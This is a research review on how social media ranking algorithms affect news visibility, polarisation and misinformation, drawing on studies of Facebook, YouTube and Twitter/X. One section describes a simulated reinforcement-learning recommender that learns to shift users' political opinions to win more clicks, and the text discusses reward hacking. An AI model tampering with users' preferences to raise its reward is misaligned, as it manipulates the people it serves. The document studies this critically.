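*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of these changes from outside the company, using reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations as a stand-in for visibility. Reactions per post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations kept posting at much the same rate. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose over the same period, so a general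 decline in Facebook use cannot explain the fall.

The fall looks larger because it is measured from April 2020 to March 2021, a period that included a presidential election. Posts averaged about 2,400 reactions in that period and about 520 at the lowest point. Measured from the average of the two preceding years, roughly 1,550, the drop is about two-thirds. Several other changes also overlapped with the removal of comments and shares, including a 2023 rule against showing several political posts in a row. The study therefore shows that Facebook's changes together reduced the visibility of news, but not how much removing comments and shares contributed.

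Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality outlets lost the most reactions and ended up level with the others. This seems to contradict the *Journal*, but Talaga and colleagues counted reactions and used outside ratings of quality, whereas the *Journal* reported views and relied on ratings by Facebook and its users.

Meta reversed course in January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it would again use signals such as likes to decide which political posts to show. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, describes treating political posts more like other posts. Average reactions to news nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193 per post, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Talaga and colleagues could not tell whether the new ranking favoured these outlets or whether the start of Donald Trump's second term drew people to them.

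### Tests that reverse over time

Facebook also ran an experiment in which a random group of users got a feed with fewer quality adjustments, the parts of the ranking formula that demote material such as clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues, who report the experiment, do not say how much less active.

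YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group without the change. In its 2021 account, YouTube mentioned only the favourable result, a 0.5% rise over two and a half months. A company that judged the change by watch time in a two-week launch test would probably have rejected it.

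A likely explanation is that people click on bait at first, then learn to expect disappointment and visit less. Neither test measured that learning directly. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee interviewed in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), said it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years, especially when nobody can be sure the benefit will come.

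Cunningham and colleagues gathered these results for a workshop with 18 participants. They represented seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. Many said that low-quality posts often get more engagement, and participants generally believed that demoting such posts improves retention. The agreement suggests that several companies ran into the same problem, but outsiders can't check results that participants described in private. Much of the published evidence in the paper comes from the same Facebook leak, so it doesn't independently confirm the problem at each platform. Jonathan Stray, one of the organisers, told Hendrix that the project aimed partly to document cases where quality also helps the business, so cases where it hurts may be under-represented.

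Comparing the engagement and quality of only the posts that users have seen can also mislead. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated among all available posts, and the ranker rewards both. A low-quality post then has to be more engaging than a high-quality one to reach the feed, so among the posts shown, the more engaging ones will be worse on average. A leaked 2019 Facebook analysis found higher predicted engagement for low-quality posts, but Cunningham notes that it is unclear whether the analysis covered all available posts or only those shown.

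### How publishers learn the score

A publisher can exploit a ranking formula without seeing it by copying posts that already do well. According to Cunningham, platforms predict engagement mostly from past engagement with the same post or similar ones. A post that succeeded once is therefore likely to succeed again on another page.

In a 2019 internal Facebook analysis, Jeff Allen found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups aimed at African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement. Facebook has demoted posts that use some cruder tricks, such as goading people into commenting, but copying persisted. In 2021 and 2022, 60% to 80% of the 20 most-viewed posts in Facebook's public reports failed basic checks, for example because the account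 was anonymous or the material was unoriginal.

Cunningham uses a simple model to explain why engaging posts would often be false. In the model, honest publishers pick their most clickable headlines from the true ones, while dishonest publishers pick from all possible headlines, so the most clickable headlines are disproportionately false. Readers learn to distrust exciting headlines but keep clicking because some are true.

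In the formal version, a headline promises the reader a value $s$. The reader gets that value if the publisher is honest and nothing otherwise. Dishonest publishers favour whatever gets the most clicks, which makes readers more suspicious of those headlines, until every headline promising more than some level $\kappa$ (kappa) gets the same click rate. The expected value of clicking must then also be the same for all of them:

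$$s \cdot \frac{f_H(s)}{f_H(s)+f_D(s)} = \kappa \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_D(s) = \frac{s-\kappa}{\kappa}\,f_H(s)$$

Here $f_H(s)$ and $f_D(s)$ describe how common honest and dishonest headlines are at each level of promise $s$. Headlines that promise less than $\kappa$ are all true, and above that level a headline is true with probability $\kappa/s$.

For example, suppose half of all headlines are honest, and the values of the honest ones are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.27. A headline with a promised value of 0.54 is honest half the time, and one with a promised value of 1 is honest only 27% of the time. If a platform shows only the headlines with the highest click rate, the average value of a click rises from 0.25 to 0.27, but the share of honest headlines falls from 50% to 42%. Removing the dishonest ones from this selection would raise the average value to 0.63.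 The ranked feed gives readers slightly more value per click than the unranked one, so it would not be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though it shows a larger share of dishonest headlines and gives far less value than it could.

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that because ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what will spread, which gradually changes what everyone can see. This could happen even if a few months with a different feed barely changed anyone's beliefs, and an experiment that only switches users' feeds would miss it. The paper is a commentary and does not measure how much the supply has changed. Facebook's records contain accounts of the process, including Peretti's statement that BuzzFeed staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

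### The case for ranking by engagement

Cunningham's case for engagement ranking is based on user retention. In experiments, ranking by engagement typically raises long-run daily use by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99%, compared with a chronological feed. In Meta's 2020 experiments, people also spent more time with the usual ranking. Stray makes a related point to Hendrix, that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something from it. These experiments do not test engagement alone, because the usual feeds also contain quality adjustments, which may account for some of the gain.

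Cunningham also separates low-quality posts, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" ones, such as nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics. Demoting low-quality posts tends to improve retention, while demoting sensitive posts often reduces it. When asked directly, users have often been fairly positive about sensitive posts too, which disappointed some platforms. On this account, platforms that demote sensitive posts often do so for moral reasons, or to satisfy advertisers and regulators, and give users less of what they want, even if they say they are serving users.

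YouTube, by contrast, says that most viewers don't want borderline videos and that it has seen no evidence that they are more engaging on average. YouTube's account and Cunningham's partly concern different material, since YouTube's borderline category is largely misinformation. If Cunningham is right about sensitive posts, better predictions of what users want would not remove them. High retention also does not rule out harm to other people.

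Many platforms now supplement engagement data by asking users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. Models predict how users who were not surveyed would answer, as they do at YouTube. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. Cunningham reports that users often rate misinformation as "informative", and that platforms compare several wordings and choose one whose answers match their own view of which posts are bad. A survey chosen this way partly reflects the company's judgment, though it looks like a neutral record of what users want.

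Surveys can still improve a feed. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models also correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of that correlation.

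## Models of how click optimisation changes and divides users

The three-post example treated users' tastes as fixed, but what people see may change their opinions, and their clicks then change what the ranker shows next. Researchers have modelled two ways this loop could divide users. A ranker that plans ahead could gain clicks by making users more predictable. Even without planning, a ranker could divide users by giving extra influence to those who like and share the most, who tend to hold extreme views.

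### A ranker that plans ahead

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) formalises user tampering, the strategy of shifting people's opinions to win more engagement later. It models recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for problems in which each choice affects later ones. The state records what the system has recommended and what the user has clicked. Each action is a recommendation, and each click earns a reward of 1. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting later clicks slightly less than earlier ones.

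That record does not show why a user clicked. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's real interests, which the system cannot observe.

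They then draw a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. One path leads from a recommendation straight to a click, as the designers intended. Another leads from a recommendation to the user's interests, and from there to later clicks. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can gain clicks by changing the user's interests. A trained policy "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on interests. The diagram can only establish that tampering is learnable, so Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simulation to see whether a policy would exploit it.

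Each simulated session has 30 recommendations, and each recommendation comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
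| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Users change only in response to posts from the opposing side. Each right-wing post multiplies a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Left-wing posts have the same effect on a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing posts. The centrist does not change.

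Tampering can increase total clicks if the session is long enough. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented figure). Seven right-wing posts then raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. Those seven posts get only 0.7 clicks on average, where left-wing posts would have got 2.8. But the next 23 posts, all left-wing, get about 17 clicks, which brings the total to about 18. Showing an unchanged user 30 left-wing posts would get 12. In a session of eight posts or fewer, showing right-wing posts first would never increase the total.

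Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a policy with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error. With the four partisan users, the policy used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side they were on. It then showed them mostly posts from the other side in the second quarter and posts from their own side in the second half. It did the same with partisan users who were not included in its training. It showed the centrist, whom it could not change, posts that matched the user's existing tastes.

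A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It picked a source at random for each of the first ten posts, then stuck with the one that had done best. Repeated training still produced the tampering policy, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider a further reason for concern, since a safer policy would have done about as well. The comparison is imperfect because the simple policy also polarised its users, as a side effect of showing them about three posts from the opposing side among the first ten.

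The division in this model depends on the rule that opposing posts harden people's views. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule on research in which seeing a lot of content from the other side often made people more polarised, and say they greatly simplified it. The effect is not reliable. In the Facebook experiment mentioned earlier, which cut the share of like-minded sources in people's feeds, attitudes did not measurably change. If opposing posts had no effect on views, showing them would only reduce clicks, and the policy would treat everyone as it treats the centrist. If like-minded posts hardened views instead, the ranker would not need to show opposing ones, and its tampering would look like ordinary personalisation.

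The other requirement is a ranker that takes into account how the posts it shows now will affect the user's later clicks. X's published ranker gives no credit for what a post will make the user click on next month. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two Facebook papers, from 2018 and 2020, as evidence that platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning, but the papers are about a general software toolkit and how often to deliver a product, not how to order political posts. Kuaishou does train its recommender with reinforcement learning, but this creates an incentive to tamper with users' opinions only if the reward includes clicks that users make after their opinions have changed.

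### Changing users without a plan

A recommender may be able to change its user base without planning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the data it will later receive. As Kasirzadeh and Evans summarise it, a recommender could do this by attracting more users who are easy to please, or by changing its existing users.

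Krueger and co-authors used population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and copies the more successful ones. Platforms do something similar when they test several versions of a ranker on live users and keep the one with the best metrics. If the test runs long enough for users to change, it can favour a version that happened to change them in ways that raised its metrics, even if every version is optimised only for the next click. Users have little time to change during a two-week launch test, but more during a comparison lasting six or twelve months.

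As a remedy, Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) proposed estimating how far a recommender would shift users' preferences and subtracting a penalty for the shift from its reward. It is hard to decide which shifts to penalise, because people also change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A recommender that kept to the user's old tastes would serve that person badly. They credit Carroll and co-authors with progress on separating natural changes from induced ones, but consider the problem unsolved. They suggest combining several models and letting only those that represent other interests, such as those of creators, optimise for the long term, while the model that represents the user optimises for the short term.

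Even a simple recommender can radicalise a simulated user if it has only extreme articles to show. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, describe an earlier model by Rossi and colleagues with one user and two articles, one at each extreme of a topic. Reading an article changes the user's opinion, and the recommender uses past clicks to choose the next article. As the user's opinion became more extreme, they clicked more, which pushed the opinion further.

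Davidson and Ye relax several of these assumptions. Their model has many users, who can like, dislike or ignore a video and watch it for different lengths of time, and the videos can take positions between the extremes. Populations that started out neutral often became polarised, but those that were already polarised did not become more so. Including neutral videos reduced polarisation when the videos covered only a few positions. Giving weight to videos that were popular with other users also reduced it, probably because videos that everyone sees counteract the tailoring of feeds to individuals. But weighting popularity can increase polarisation if extreme users do most of the liking.

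### When the most active users set the ranking

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) model a platform that ranks posts by popularity and shows everyone the same ranking. The users want to know something, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each starts with a rough private estimate. Both these estimates and the positions of the posts cluster around the truth. A headline shows only which side of a dividing line the post is on, so users must click to learn exactly what it claims. Most users prefer posts from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on posts near the top.

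After clicking on a post, a user may "highlight" it by liking or sharing it. Users highlight only posts close to their own estimate, and users far from the dividing line are more likely to highlight at all. In the simplest version of the paper's formula, a user exactly on the line never highlights anything, and the chance of being someone who highlights is 39% for a user one standard deviation from the line and 86% for a user two standard deviations from it.

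A click adds 1 to a post's popularity, and a highlight adds a further $\eta$ (eta), a weight that the platform chooses. Germano and colleagues show that, over many runs, the clicks that go to posts at position $y$ are approximately

$$\text{clicks}(y) \propto \bigl(1+\eta\,\mu_H(y)\bigr)\,f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is how common such posts are and $\mu_H(y)$ is how many highlights they get per click. If $\eta$ is zero, clicks follow the supply of posts. As $\eta$ grows, clicks increasingly follow the highlights.

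For example, suppose 80% of posts are moderate and get 0.05 highlights per click, while 20% are extreme and get 0.2. With $\eta$ at zero, extreme posts receive 20% of clicks. With $\eta$ at 100, a moderate post has a weight of 6 and an extreme one a weight of 21, so extreme posts receive 47% of clicks. Moderate users click on extreme posts more often because those posts are now at the top, not because anyone's opinions or tastes have changed.

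In the paper's simulations, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 100 increased the distance between what the two sides clicked on from 1.8 to 2.8. Well over half of this final division was already present at $\eta = 0$, when highlights count for nothing, because people prefer their own side. The average distance between the clicked posts and the truth, which the paper calls misinformation, rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Both measures concern what people read, and the model does not track how their opinions change afterwards.

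The extra division depends on extreme users highlighting more than moderates. When Germano and colleagues gave everyone the same chance of being a highlighter, raising $\eta$ instead lowered polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3 and misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7. Most users' estimates are near the truth, so most highlights then go to posts near it. Raising $\eta$ can also reduce misinformation if the truth is far from the dividing line, because well-informed users then highlight most and a high $\eta$ helps accurate posts rise.

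There is good evidence that activity around political news is concentrated at the extremes. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study of over 10 million American Facebook users by Bakshy and co-authors, which found that shares of news about politics and world affairs clustered at both ends of the political spectrum, while shares of sport, entertainment and travel stories did not. A ranking system that gives the same weight to shares on every topic could therefore divide people over politics while helping them find a good film.

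Real ranking systems fit the other half of the model less well. Facebook and X have both given heavy weight to active responses such as replies and shares, but X applies its weights to predictions of how each viewer will respond, not to a post's popularity. If the predictions are good, a moderate user who never shares extreme posts will not see many of them just because other people share them. Popularity can still affect the ranking, because such predictions are based on past engagement.

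Germano and colleagues also consider a personalised version with separate rankings for the two sides. A parameter $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how far each side's ranking ignores the other side's clicks and highlights, from 0 for a shared ranking to 1 for complete separation. Raising $\lambda$ increases both engagement and polarisation, even if moderates highlight as much as anyone else. It has little effect on misinformation, because each side mostly swaps the other side's posts for equally inaccurate ones from its own. A platform that aims to reduce disagreement, rather than increase clicks, can also separate users, and in some network models it does so by weakening the ties between people who disagree.

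### A tax on likes and shares

In this model a platform that cares only about engagement sets $\eta$ as high as it can, while a society that cares only about misinformation and polarisation would set it near zero. Germano and colleagues propose to narrow the gap with an "engagement tax", which charges the platform an amount $\tau$ (tau) for every highlight:

$$\text{profit}(\eta) = \text{engagement}(\eta) - \tau \cdot \text{highlights}(\eta)$$

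A tax on likes and shares would make the platform pay for harm to third parties, as a carbon tax makes polluters pay. When an extreme user shares a post, the ranking moves it up for everyone else. An authority could count likes and shares, whereas taxing misinformation directly would require someone to judge what is false.

Germano and colleagues argue that a higher tax leads the platform to choose a lower $\eta$. In their basic model, however, the platform would switch suddenly from the highest possible $\eta$ to zero. Each user clicks on exactly one post, so the number of clicks is fixed and engagement can grow only through highlights, each worth 1 to the platform. With a tax of 0.9 per highlight, the platform still gains 0.1 from each one and keeps $\eta$ as high as possible. With a tax of 1.1, it loses 0.1 on each one and cuts $\eta$ to zero. For the response to be gradual, the model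 would have to include something else, such as advertisers who dislike extreme posts.

A tax on all highlights would also discourage useful ones, such as recommendations of films and restaurants. Germano and colleagues suggest higher rates for politics or health, but somebody would then have to classify the posts. They also note that a platform might respond by personalising more, which also raises engagement and polarisation, so regulators might have to control both highlighting and personalisation.

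### Surveys around Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook switched to "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to comments, reactions and shares and so corresponds to a higher $\eta$. Germano and colleagues therefore looked for a later rise in polarisation among the people most exposed to the switch. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with that in a less exposed one.

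The Italian data came from about 26,600 interviews that the polling company Ipsos conducted from June 2017 to June 2018. The exposed group was people who relied on the internet to form political opinions. After the January 2018 change, their chance of placing themselves outside the moderate centre rose by about 5 percentage points relative to other people, from a general level of 36%. The two groups had moved in parallel before then, and the difference became statistically significant only from the third month after the change.

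The measure of affective polarisation also rose. Germano and colleagues describe the effect as about 0.9 standard deviations, but their estimate of 0.067, on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57, works out to about 0.12 standard deviations. The measure is based on how likely people said they were to vote for each party, not on a feeling thermometer, and someone can rule out voting for a party without disliking its supporters.

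Italy held a general election in March 2018, which could have affected people who follow politics online differently from everyone else. The results hold when Germano and colleagues compare 2017 with only April to December 2018, which excludes the campaign but not any lasting effect of the election. The interviews didn't ask about Facebook, so the study uses internet use instead. This is a reasonable substitute, since 60% of Italians used Facebook at the time, but it includes much other online activity.

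The American data come from six Pew Research Center surveys between January 2016 and July 2019, which identify Facebook users and allow them to be compared with users of other social media. The share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 percentage points relative to the other users, from a general level of 19%. In the most demanding version of the analysis, Facebook users were about 5 points less likely than the others to choose these labels before the change and about 2 points more likely afterwards.

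This result is more fragile than the Italian one. When Germano and colleagues drop the surveys from 2016, a presidential election year, the estimate stays near 7 points, but none of its four versions is significant at the 5% level and only one is significant at the 10% level. The surveys were also too few and too irregular to show clearly whether the two groups had moved in parallel beforehand.

In both countries, the analysis groups people by the media they used when they were interviewed. If moderate people left Facebook or stopped following politics online during 2018, the exposed group would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind. Facebook also changed several things at once. For instance, it gave less weight to interactions between strangers, which amounts to more personalisation in the model. The surveys are consistent with the popularity loop, but also with these other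 explanations.

### Rankings that react to real people

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested the loop on live participants. Germano and Gómez co-wrote the paper, so it develops their model and is not an independent check. The model places users and news articles on a five-point scale from extreme left to extreme right. It assumes that people click more on articles near the top of a list, that they prefer articles matching their own position, and that those with extreme views like and share more.

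A first experiment measured all three. In May and June 2025, 432 Americans each saw four lists of ten articles, about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each list covered a single event and had two articles for each point on the scale. The order was random. Participants had to click on one article and then say whether they would like it, share it, do both or neither.

Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%, so an article in the top place was about twice as likely to be clicked as it would be in the bottom one. Participants in the centre picked centrist articles about twice as often as chance, and those at the extremes picked articles that matched their own position about 1.5 times as often as chance. About half of the participants at either extreme would have liked or shared the article they read, compared with 30% to 40% of the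 rest. Extreme users are more active, but the difference is much smaller than in Germano and colleagues' formula, where people in the middle hardly ever highlight.

D'Ignazi and colleagues put these measured rates into simulations and varied $\eta$ and $\lambda$ separately. Raising either made the clicked articles more extreme and widened the gap between left and right. The modest difference in activity was therefore enough for the loop to work. Personalisation had the larger effect. Separate rankings with no reward for likes and shares polarised users more than a shared ranking with a very large reward. A platform could therefore remove likes and shares from its formula and still divide its users if it ranked each side's articles only by that side's clicks.

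The second experiment had 1,534 participants, whose clicks, likes and shares changed the order in which later participants saw the articles. One version used a shared ranking based only on clicks. The other used separate rankings for left, centre and right, and a like or share added 100 times as much to an article's popularity as a click. Each version ran three times for each topic, with about 250 choices per run.

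The personalised version increased clicks on extreme articles from participants' own side by about 20%, in both the left-leaning and right-leaning groups. Clicks on centrist articles fell by 15% to 20%. Centrist participants' clicks did not change significantly. In the shared ranking, centrist articles averaged position 2.4 out of 10. In the right-leaning group's separate ranking, extreme-right articles ranked highest, averaging position 3.2. The shift was milder in the left-leaning group's ranking, where moderate-left and centrist articles still ranked slightly above extreme-left ones.

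The clicked articles became more extreme on all four topics, though not significantly so for climate change. The gap between left and right widened on every topic except gender policies. Each version was run only three times per topic, and an early streak of clicks affects everything that follows, so chance could have shaped some of these differences between topics. D'Ignazi and colleagues repeated their tests on blocks of 10 to 50 consecutive clicks and found the same pattern of significance, but they had too few runs to compare whole runs with each other.

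This is the strongest evidence that the loop can work with real people, although the setting made it more likely. Participants had to choose a political article, whereas Facebook users can scroll past politics to something else. In the first experiment, many participants placed themselves at the extremes, so strong partisans were not the small but vocal minority that the theory assumes. The weight of 100 is also higher, relative to a click, than any positive weight in X's August formula. On the other hand, D'Ignazi and colleagues point out that their participants could highlight an article only once, while real users can comment repeatedly. Participants also could not leave an angry reply, although people do engage with posts they disagree with.

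The live experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares together, so only the simulations separate their effects. Nobody has run the experiment on a subject where moderates are as active as extremists, which would test the most important assumption in Germano and colleagues' model. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky as platforms where researchers could look for weaker effects. They measured only what people chose to read, not whether it changed their opinions or their feelings about the other side.

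### Sorting people across issues

Each of these models either places people on a single line from left to right or treats each topic separately, so none can represent sorting, in which opinions on unrelated issues become aligned. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre argued in 2024 that recommenders may sort society in this way.

Suppose a town of 100 people is evenly split over both a tax rise and a new bypass. If the two opinions are unrelated, there are 25 people with each combination of views, and everyone agrees with 74 of the other 99 on at least one issue. Now suppose that everyone who supports the tax rise also supports the bypass, and everyone who opposes one opposes the other. Each person agrees with 49 others on both issues and with 50 on neither. A measure of ideological polarisation that took one issue at a time would show no change, because the town is still split 50 to 50 on each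 question and nobody's position is more extreme. But people may more easily come to dislike the half of the town that disagrees with them on both issues.

A recommender could contribute to this if it matched people by their overall behaviour and people then adopted the opinions they saw. A user who likes posts in favour of the tax would receive posts that similar users liked, including posts about the bypass, and might pick up the view common in that group. X's retrieval system, Phoenix, does match people by their overall behaviour, but it is much less certain that people adopt enough of what they see. If they don't, the recommender only reveals alignments that already exist. If the platform matched people separately on each issue, their views on the tax would no longer affect which posts about the bypass they saw.

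## Comparisons of what feeds amplify with what users say they want

The models and live experiments on click ranking measure what people click on, like and share. They do not measure whether people wanted the posts they were shown. Two studies of real feeds on Twitter (now X) surveyed users, one about individual posts and the other about their values in general. In both, the platform's ranking promoted some material that clashed with users' answers.

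### Twitter's ranking against a time-ordered feed

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 through a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and use Twitter more than once a week. Each installed a browser extension that copied the top ten posts from their engagement-ranked feed and covered the screen while it worked. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, as the reference feed. Some people took part more than once, which brought the total to 1,730 pairs of feeds.

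Participants then answered questions about all these posts in random order. They rated the emotions the author expressed and those they felt themselves. If a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

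Posts in the ranked feed were angrier and more partisan. According to the supplement to the 2023 version of Milli and colleagues' paper, 62% of the ranked feed's political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the time-ordered feed, and 44% attacked the poster's political opponents, compared with 37%. Across all posts, expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher, but the average rose only from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, because most posts in both feeds weren't angry at all. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the posts instead of readers, so readers' own biases probably don't explain the difference.

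The ranked posts also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. About 38% of the political posts in the ranked feed had this effect, compared with 34% in the time-ordered feed. Most political posts in either feed didn't change how readers felt about the other side.

Users wanted 65% of the ranked posts and 63% of the time-ordered ones, a small but statistically significant difference. However, they didn't want 22% of the political posts in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the time-ordered feed. If the goal is to show people what they say they want, only Twitter's choice of political posts would fail Laidlaw and colleagues' test for reward hacking, because the ranking did worse than the time-ordered reference feed only on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so a company that watched only time spent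 would have missed this problem.

### More posts from the other side

Milli and colleagues found little evidence for the common worry that engagement ranking surrounds people with those who agree with them. For left-leaning users, right-leaning posts made up 8% of the political posts in the time-ordered feed and 16% in the ranked one. For right-leaning users, left-leaning posts made up 21% in both feeds, but the share they rated as far left rose from 4% in the time-ordered feed to 8% in the ranked one.

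The ranking showed left-leaning users more posts from the other side, which made them less isolated from it. It also left people thinking worse of their opponents. Part of the reason may be that the ranked feed showed more posts from strangers. In that feed, 57% of posts came from accounts that users followed, compared with 69% in the time-ordered feed.

Elon Musk's account makes the comparison harder to interpret. His posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, about one in twelve of all the ranked posts, and 151 times in the time-ordered ones. No other account gained more than 144 appearances. The newsletter Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the ranked feed partly reflected a decision about one account, so the study tested Twitter's actual feed rather than engagement ranking alone.

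Participants were also younger than American Twitter users overall, and 77% of them leaned left. The result for right-leaning users therefore comes from only 188 people.

### The values that X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds with people's general values. They recruited 715 active American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured participants' values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

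A browser extension collected posts from X's "Following" feed, which comes from the accounts a person follows, and its "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects. A language model trained on human judgements then scored how strongly each post expressed different values. Epstein and colleagues used these scores to estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. X favoured posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It held back posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

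The researchers compared these preferences with each participant's own order of values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's values correlated with the posts of the accounts they followed at 0.30 on average. The correlation with what X promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, it was again clearly negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04. The evidence that X's ranking works against users' values is therefore good for Democrats and weak for Republicans.

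Even for Democrats, a negative correlation doesn't mean the For You feed consists mainly of posts they object to. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 60 posts about caring and 20 about tradition. If X shows a third of the caring posts and half of the tradition posts, it favours tradition, but the user still sees 20 posts about caring and 10 about tradition.

Ranking a value low is also different from rejecting an opinion. A Democrat who puts tradition near the bottom of the list may still enjoy a post about a village fair. Milli and colleagues recorded which political side each post took, so their results are better evidence about disagreement.

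### Why an angry reply counts like a friendly one

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did on X in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table gives the average correlation between participants' values and the values in the posts they responded to and, for comparison, the values in the posts X selected.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
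|---|---|---|
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by X | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted what fitted their values, but their replies had little relation to their values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. A reply is an ambiguous signal because people reply both to agree and to object. If Ana writes "at last" under one post about the bus lane and "resign" under another, a system that records only her actions stores two replies and predicts that she is more likely to reply to both kinds of post. To tell them apart, it would need more data, such as whether she also liked the post or what her reply said.

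The weights a feed gives to likes and replies can determine whether it ranks posts a user agrees with above those they disagree with. Suppose a user likes 12% of the posts they agree with and replies to 1% of them, and likes 1% of the posts they disagree with and replies to 2%. In X's 2023 code, a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so a post the user agrees with would score 0.195 and one they disagree with 0.275. With the August 2026 weight of 5 for a reply, the post they agree with would score higher, at 0.110 compared with 0.105.

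Other evidence also suggests that disagreement attracts responses. ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content* summarises field studies in which researchers showed paid political posts on Facebook to more than half a million Americans. People were more likely to engage with posts for causes that clashed with their ideology, such as gun control for conservatives. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* calls this the "confrontation effect" and attributes it largely to outrage.

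The effect does not extend to every kind of engagement. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* summarises the X study as showing that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study's figures for likes and reposts show the opposite. The 2021 study *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found more shares for posts about the opposing group but had no data on who engaged with them, so its totals can't show whether users engage more with content they disagree with.

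Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values and X responds by showing them more such posts, which draw more replies. The evidence is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies.

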